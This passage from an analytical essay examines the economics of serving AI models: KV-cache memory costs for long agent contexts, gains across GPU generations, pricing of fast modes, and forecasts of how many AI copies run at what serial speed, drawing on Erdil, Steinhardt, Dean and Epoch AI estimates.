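All the costs so far are for short texts. For long texts, Erdil uses the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, whose KV cache takes up about 360 kilobytes per token. At 100,000 tokens, the cache of a single request is 36 gigabytes, and the GPUs must read all of it for each new token. Generating a million tokens therefore requires reading 36 petabytes, which takes one H100 about three hours at 3.3 terabytes per second and costs $6.06. The arithmetic on the weights costs about $0.14.

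Larger batches don't help, because each request has its own cache. With more than seven requests, the GPUs spend longer reading the caches than the 244 gigabytes of weights. Eight H100s would have room for only 11 such requests.

The remedy has to come from the model's design. Attention uses many parallel "heads", each comparing the new token with the earlier ones in its own way. In Mistral Large 2, 12 heads share each stored record, so the GPU has only 12 operations to do for each byte of cache it reads. An H100 could do about 300 in the time it takes to read that byte, so utilization is at most 4%. If every head had its own record, the limit would be below 1%. Speculative decoding raises these limits because one read of the cache can then serve several tokens.

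DeepSeek-V3 shrinks the cache much further, to about 60 kilobytes per token, by storing one compressed vector per layer for each token and using it for all heads. At 100,000 tokens, reading the cache then costs about $1.00 per million tokens. But each head has to work with 512 numbers per earlier token instead of 128. At this length, attention takes about 1.6 trillion operations per new token, over 20 times as many as the weights do. At full speed, this arithmetic costs $0.90 per million tokens, nearly as much as the memory reads. A larger batch doesn't help here either, since both costs grow with every request.

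Some newer models avoid storing most of the record. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe Kimi K3, an open Chinese model from 2026, in which about three layers out of four keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing record. This saves less space in practice, because the serving software also stores copies of the summary at intervals so that a later request can resume from them.

Long contexts are a special case in Erdil's paper but normal for AI agents. An agent sends its whole history back to the model after each tool call, so the input keeps growing while each reply stays short. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes a benchmark built from 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Nearly all of the input repeats earlier requests, so if the servers kept every cache, the median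 request could reuse 99.2% of it, leaving roughly 1,100 new tokens to process.

The sample leans toward long sessions because SemiAnalysis excluded those with fewer than 20 requests. But Artificial Analysis, in a separate benchmark for agents, also finds that coding agents routinely use more than 100,000 tokens of context. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) goes further and says that such work now dominates the traffic of commercial services. If so, the short-context curves in Erdil's paper describe a minority of what providers serve, and memory bandwidth matters more than those curves suggest.

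### Newer machines

Erdil also compared the cost of serving Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights on three generations of NVIDIA chips. Top speed rose from 105 tokens per second on the V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. At a fixed cost per token, each generation was about 25% faster and needed half as many GPUs as the one before. He left open whether the next generation, Blackwell, would continue the trend.

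Patel and colleagues compared H100s with NVIDIA's racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs, using DeepSeek R1. The racks produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar at 40 tokens per second per user, and up to 65 times as many at 116. These gains are much larger than Erdil's 25% increase in speed, which is equivalent to halving the cost at a fixed speed when cost rises with the cube of speed.

The factor of 65 is partly due to the speed chosen for the comparison. Any chip becomes extremely expensive to use close to its top speed, so a comparison at that speed makes its successor look much better. But 116 tokens per second is also the speed Erdil recommends in his table for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s. If H100s are already close to their top speed there, his curve for this model is too optimistic.

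Several of his assumptions had also changed. He assumed machines of eight GPUs, so his 54-GPU instance for DeepSeek-V3 spans seven machines and has to use the slow links between them. In a 72-GPU rack, the whole instance would fit on the fast network, which carries about nine times as much data per second as those links. The test also used a mixture-of-experts model, which benefits from being spread across many GPUs, rather than a dense one. The racks used 4-bit weights, while the H100s used 8-bit weights. With 8-bit weights on both, the largest gain in tokens per GPU falls from 100-fold to 65-fold.

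Two Blackwell products, the B200 and the GB200, show the effect of the rack because they have the same processor, but the B200 comes in machines of eight and the GB200 in racks of 72. At 60 tokens per second, a GPU in a rack produced almost three times as many tokens as one in a small machine. At 130, the advantage had vanished, and the rack's tokens cost more. At that speed, batches are small and send so little data that even the slow links have capacity to spare. The rack therefore lowers the cost of moderate speeds without raising the maximum, as one would expect if fixed delays set the top speed.

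Because of such differences, a chip's rated arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how much text it can serve. In November, Li (2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much in a year as its 8-bit arithmetic capacity did.

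The next generation of hardware may widen the gap. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that in NVIDIA's own tests on coding agents, its Vera Rubin racks produced up to 30 times the output per megawatt of the latest Blackwell racks, at up to 35 times lower cost per token. These are a vendor's best cases, and like the 65-fold gain over the H100, they probably depend partly on the speed chosen.

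### What customers pay for speed

In February 2026, Anthropic began to sell a "fast mode" for its model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Patel and colleagues, it is roughly 2.5 times as fast and costs 6 to 12 times as much. Ordinary GPUs produce much the same ratio with smaller batches, so fast mode doesn't require the new hardware that some users suspected. On B200s, DeepSeek R1 cost about $0.56 per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second and about $4 at 125, which is seven times as much for 2.5 times the speed.

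So over this range, cost rises slightly faster than the square of speed. Under Steinhardt's scaling argument, in which doubling the cost quadruples the speed, the surcharge would be about 60%. In Erdil's simple formula, cost never exceeds three times the arithmetic minimum. The complete model allows for the steeper rise because it includes both the delays and the traffic that make small batches necessary. Anthropic's price is weaker evidence than the DeepSeek measurements because it includes an unknown profit margin.

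The surcharge also depends on software. At 150 tokens per second on a Blackwell rack, having DeepSeek R1 propose several tokens at a time cut the cost per million tokens from $2.35 to $0.11. A provider that adopts such a technique gets a different curve of cost against speed on the same chips.

By Erdil's rule, a customer with α = 3 values a token at 2.5 times the speed almost 16 times as highly, and would buy fast mode even at 12 times the price. A customer with α below 2 would refuse it at six times the price. Patel and colleagues describe a customer who should buy it, whose agent runs experiments on a $3.3 million GPU rack that sits idle while the agent thinks. With a model 2.5 times slower, the customer would need 2.5 times as many racks to do the same work, at an extra cost of nearly $5 million. This assumes that the agent spends almost all of its time thinking. If the slow agent spends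 half its time waiting for experiments to finish, fast mode saves about $1.4 million worth of racks.

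## From serving speed to the amount of AI labor

For each model, the tables in Erdil's paper list how many GPUs form an instance, how many requests an instance serves at once, and how fast it generates tokens for each request. These figures and the number of GPUs a company owns determine how many requests the company can run at once and how quickly it can finish each one. The paper does not forecast how much work AI systems will do.

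Suppose a company devotes 100,000 H100s to serving Llama 3.1 405B (the fleet size is an assumption that doesn't come from the paper). At the setting Erdil selects as the best balance of speed and price, each instance of the model runs on eight GPUs and serves 58 requests at once. The fleet can then run 12,500 instances and serve 725,000 requests at once. Forecasters would call these 725,000 "copies" of the AI, although each group of 58 shares one set of weights. The fastest setting in the paper uses 48 GPUs per instance, and with one request per instance the fleet can run about 2,100 copies.

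| Setting | Copies | Serial speed (tokens/s) | Total output (tokens/s) | Time for 10 million dependent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 725,000 | 61 | 44 million | 46 hours |
| Fastest | 2,083 | 122 | 254,000 | 23 hours |

Doubling the speed cuts total output by a factor of 174. This is an extreme case because Erdil ignored cost when he looked for the maximum speed. A dense model could handle several more requests per instance with little loss of speed. Ten per instance would give about 21,000 copies, still only 3% of the number in the balanced setting.

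The last column is for a chain of reasoning in which every token depends on the ones before. More chips would let the company run more chains but wouldn't make any chain finish sooner. The better setting depends on how many independent chains the work can be divided into. With 2,000 chains, the fast fleet finishes in 23 hours and the balanced one in 46. With 725,000 chains, the balanced fleet still takes 46 hours, while the fast one takes about 11 months.

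### Two forecasts of copies and speed

Steinhardt (2023) forecast both quantities for a hypothetical language model of 2030 in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* Steinhardt estimated that humans think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, per minute. By that standard, Erdil's two settings for Llama 3.1 405B are 7 and 15 times as fast as a person. Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, or about 42 tokens per second. Leading models had already reached that speed by spring 2026, when Epoch AI found them running at roughly 30 to 60 tokens per second.

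Steinhardt estimated the number of copies by reasoning that a developer can run a model on the chips that trained it. Training GPT-3 took as much arithmetic as generating 900 billion tokens, which is about 3,400 years of thinking at human speed. He projected training budgets and the supply of data to 2030 and got 1.8 million years, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million. The real number is probably lower, because chips generally use less of their arithmetic capacity in decoding than in training. Decoding uses about 17% of it in Erdil's balanced setting.

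Steinhardt added that 1.8 million copies at five times human speed could do all this work in 2.4 months, but that would take about six of the training clusters he describes. Elsewhere in the post, he estimates that one cluster could run 1.5 million copies at human speed. That is equivalent to only 300,000 copies at five times human speed, because speeding up each copy doesn't add computing power.

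The boldest figure is a speed of 125 times human thought, about 1,040 tokens per second, for five times the price. It relies on Steinhardt's earlier scaling argument that one copy running k² times as fast can replace k³ ordinary copies. With k = 5, each copy runs 25 times as fast and their number falls by a factor of 125, from 1.8 million to 14,400. The post gives 360,000 copies, but at that speed they would produce five times the original output, rather than the fifth that the argument implies.

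Network latency limits the speedup from adding GPUs. Steinhardt estimated that GPT-3 would run at least 30 times as fast on 576 GPUs as on eight. Erdil's simple formula, applied to H100s, gives 68 tokens per second on eight GPUs, 148 on the optimal 42, and only 56 on 576. In his complete model, which arranges large exchanges of data more efficiently, 576 GPUs are still only about a third faster than eight. Erdil lists maximum speeds with speculative decoding for five models, and none exceeds 215 tokens per second, or 26 times human speed.

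Some smaller models passed 125 times human speed in 2026, but they ran on specialized chips such as Cerebras's. So Steinhardt's speed was attainable, but his exchange rate between speed and price doesn't hold for GPUs.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, calculates a similar tradeoff between speed and number of copies, under different assumptions, for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The forecast assumes that 1,000 future inference chips, each with 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, serve a model of 10 trillion parameters. If each chip runs one instance of the model, it has room for 440 requests of 20,000 tokens, so the chips together run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If each instance uses ten chips and handles only ten requests, the chips together run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each.

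Speed rises 30-fold while total output falls by a factor of 15. Under Steinhardt's rule, the same speedup would reduce output by a factor of only 5.5. Dean's speed comes from memory alone, because an instance has ten times the bandwidth and reads a third as much data per pass. The calculation assumes that communication between the ten chips causes no bottleneck.

At 1,350 tokens per second, each token takes 0.74 milliseconds. Kozyrakis and others at NVIDIA use optimistic figures of three exchanges per layer and 1.5 microseconds per exchange. Dean's model has 250 layers, so these exchanges would add 1.1 milliseconds per token and lower the speed to about 540 tokens per second. With Erdil's simple formula, the speed would fall to about 200 tokens per second. Speculative decoding, which Dean leaves out, could recover some of the loss.

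Dean acknowledges that the forecast doesn't fully account for communication between chips, but doubts that this would change the results much. His doubt is more reasonable for the settings he expects companies to choose. He projects 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens per second in early 2027, and 600,000 at 430 tokens per second by the end of the year, when the model has shrunk to 2 trillion parameters. Based on his memory figures, the earlier setting needs about four chips per instance, and communication delays would lower its speed to between 160 and 180 tokens per second.

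The number of copies is more sensitive to the length of the context. The median request in SemiAnalysis's coding sessions was seven times as long as Dean assumes. At that length, with the same cache design, one of his chips would hold about 60 requests instead of 440.

### What sets the number of copies

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarizes an Epoch AI estimate that starts from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits the production of AI chips. Epoch AI projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027, converted them into an equivalent number of NVIDIA GB300 GPUs, and multiplied that by the number of agents each GPU could run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model.

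Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that the chips could support about 30 to 170 million agents on the most capable models. The estimate is 30 to 60 million for Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion, at least 30 times as many, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Running day and night, the 1.9 billion agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Stewart assumes that all the chips run agents, but delays in building data centers could keep some of them offline.

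Li used chip sales and Epoch AI's index of inference performance to calculate that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. The result depends on how well the index represents agents' work. Dean had projected that the world's AI computing power, measured in arithmetic, would grow 2.25-fold a year. Even if that projection had been exact, it would have understated the growth in the number of agents.

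In May 2026, Epoch AI compared supply with demand. To estimate supply, it calculated how much text Kimi K2.6 could generate on all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI arithmetic capacity. The theoretical model overestimated measured output fivefold on average, so the analysts calibrated it against 111 benchmark runs. The fit implied that chips reach only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, though this figure also includes the effect of time spent sending data between GPUs. It also implied that each token takes an extra 5 milliseconds regardless of batch size.

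These chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, or 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Epoch AI required at least 35 tokens per second for each user, so these totals correspond to at most 570 million and 14 million copies, respectively. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and context length.

Demand appears to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by the number of tokens Google processes and an outside estimate for all providers. Epoch AI also calculated that software engineers would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second if all those who use AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple. The upper figure is eight times what the chips could supply with the longest prompts.

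The estimates of demand and supply are both uncertain. The token counts include an unknown share of tokens from small models, and price cuts encouraged some of the growth. For supply, Epoch AI treated every request as new, although an agent's requests mostly repeat earlier input that the servers may have in cache. Reusing that input could raise the capacity for long prompts several times over. The evidence for rapid growth in demand is therefore stronger than the evidence for a shortage at any particular date.

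In October, Li and Bye raised the opposite possibility, a glut. If only 20% of the computing power in their main estimate earned money at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The two analyses are compatible because one extrapolates tokens and the other extrapolates revenue. If prices fall by half each year, tenfold growth in tokens brings only fivefold growth in revenue.

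Prices for a given level of ability have fallen much faster than that. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, whose results Stewart reports, found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by about 47% per quarter over three years, or 13-fold a year. This assumes that a cheap new model is as useful as an expensive old one with the same benchmark score. Multiplying the price decline by the growth in chip capacity would overestimate the number of agents, because better chips account for part of the decline. Still, for work that models can already do, the number of affordable copies is rising much faster than the speed of each one. Erdil found that a new generation of NVIDIA chips raised speed at a fixed cost by only about 25%.

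### Why twice the compute may do more than twice the work

If a company only runs more copies of the same model, twice the chips can at best do twice the work. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Train once, deploy many* that the company can get more than twice the work by also training a better model. It pays for the training once, however many copies it later runs, and every copy benefits.

Their argument has two assumptions. Let T be the computing power spent on training, I the computing power spent on running the model, and f(T, I) the output. With a fixed model, doubling I doubles the output. A company can also train less and make up for it by running the model more, for example by sampling many answers and checking which is best. If it divides T by x, it has to multiply I by x^c to get the same output:

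f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · x^c)

Setting x equal to T gives f(1, I · T^c). Because output is proportional to the second argument, it follows that

output ∝ I · T^c

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate from earlier work that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both T and I quadruples output, because the company runs twice as many copies and each is twice as productive. If c were 0.5, the same change would multiply output by 2.8.

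One objection is that training and inference can replace each other only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that their argument requires this substitution to work only while the ratio of T to I stays within fixed bounds, as it does when a company increases both together. They accept that the gains must eventually end, because no amount of training can reduce the computation per token below about one operation.

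They also apply the formula to an imaginary economy in which AI systems make computer chips and use all of them to train and run more AI. Each doubling of the chips also leads to a better model, so growth keeps accelerating. With c = 1 and half the chips used for training, the equations give an infinite number of chips after a finite time. The example assumes that chips never wear out and that output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers, so it illustrates the direction of the effect rather than its likely size.

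The formula also ignores serial speed. It gives the same result for a million tokens from one copy as for one token from each of a million copies. More training compute can even make each copy slower. Under the scaling rule Steinhardt uses, a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute. By Erdil's rule of thumb, a dense model's top speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its size. Ten times the training compute would then reduce top speed by 44%, so a chain of 10 million tokens would take 1.8 times as long.

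### From tokens to work

However, the better model might do the same job in 3 million tokens instead of 10 million, in which case it would finish sooner even at half the speed. Output measured in tokens would then fall, even though the company gets the same work done in less time.

Converting tokens into human labor is harder still. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. Another method, which compares the chips' computing power with a human brain's, gave about 100,000 workers, some 500 times fewer.

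Steinhardt's figure for human thinking speed, 380 words per minute, has a similar problem because it counts the fragments in which people think. The study it comes from found that the same thoughts in full sentences would come to about 4,200 words per minute. By that measure, Steinhardt's 2030 model would generate words at about half the human rate. Steinhardt also points out that each word conveys less when a model is verbose, but that a model can produce finished code or referenced arguments far faster than a person can.

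Fast text generation helps less when an agent has to use software made for people. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the best agent in early 2026 succeeded about as often as humans, according to the blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026). But agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, and steps took longer as the task went on. The post concludes that agents are no faster than people at such tasks.

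Tools and experiments also take time that faster decoding can't shorten. Suppose the chain of 10 million tokens takes 46 hours to generate, plus 46 hours of waiting for test results. Doubling the serial speed then reduces the total from 92 hours to 69, and no speed could bring it below 46. More copies can help if the experiments can run in parallel, but those experiments may need chips too. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, the leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. Dean keeps the researchers' share low because, if there were more of them, they would have too little computing power to test their ideas.

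People may also have to check the work. In 2023, Steinhardt guessed that the model of 2030 could work for several human-equivalent days before it needed correction. Someone would then have to correct it every several hours if it ran at five times human speed, and every ten minutes or so at 125 times.
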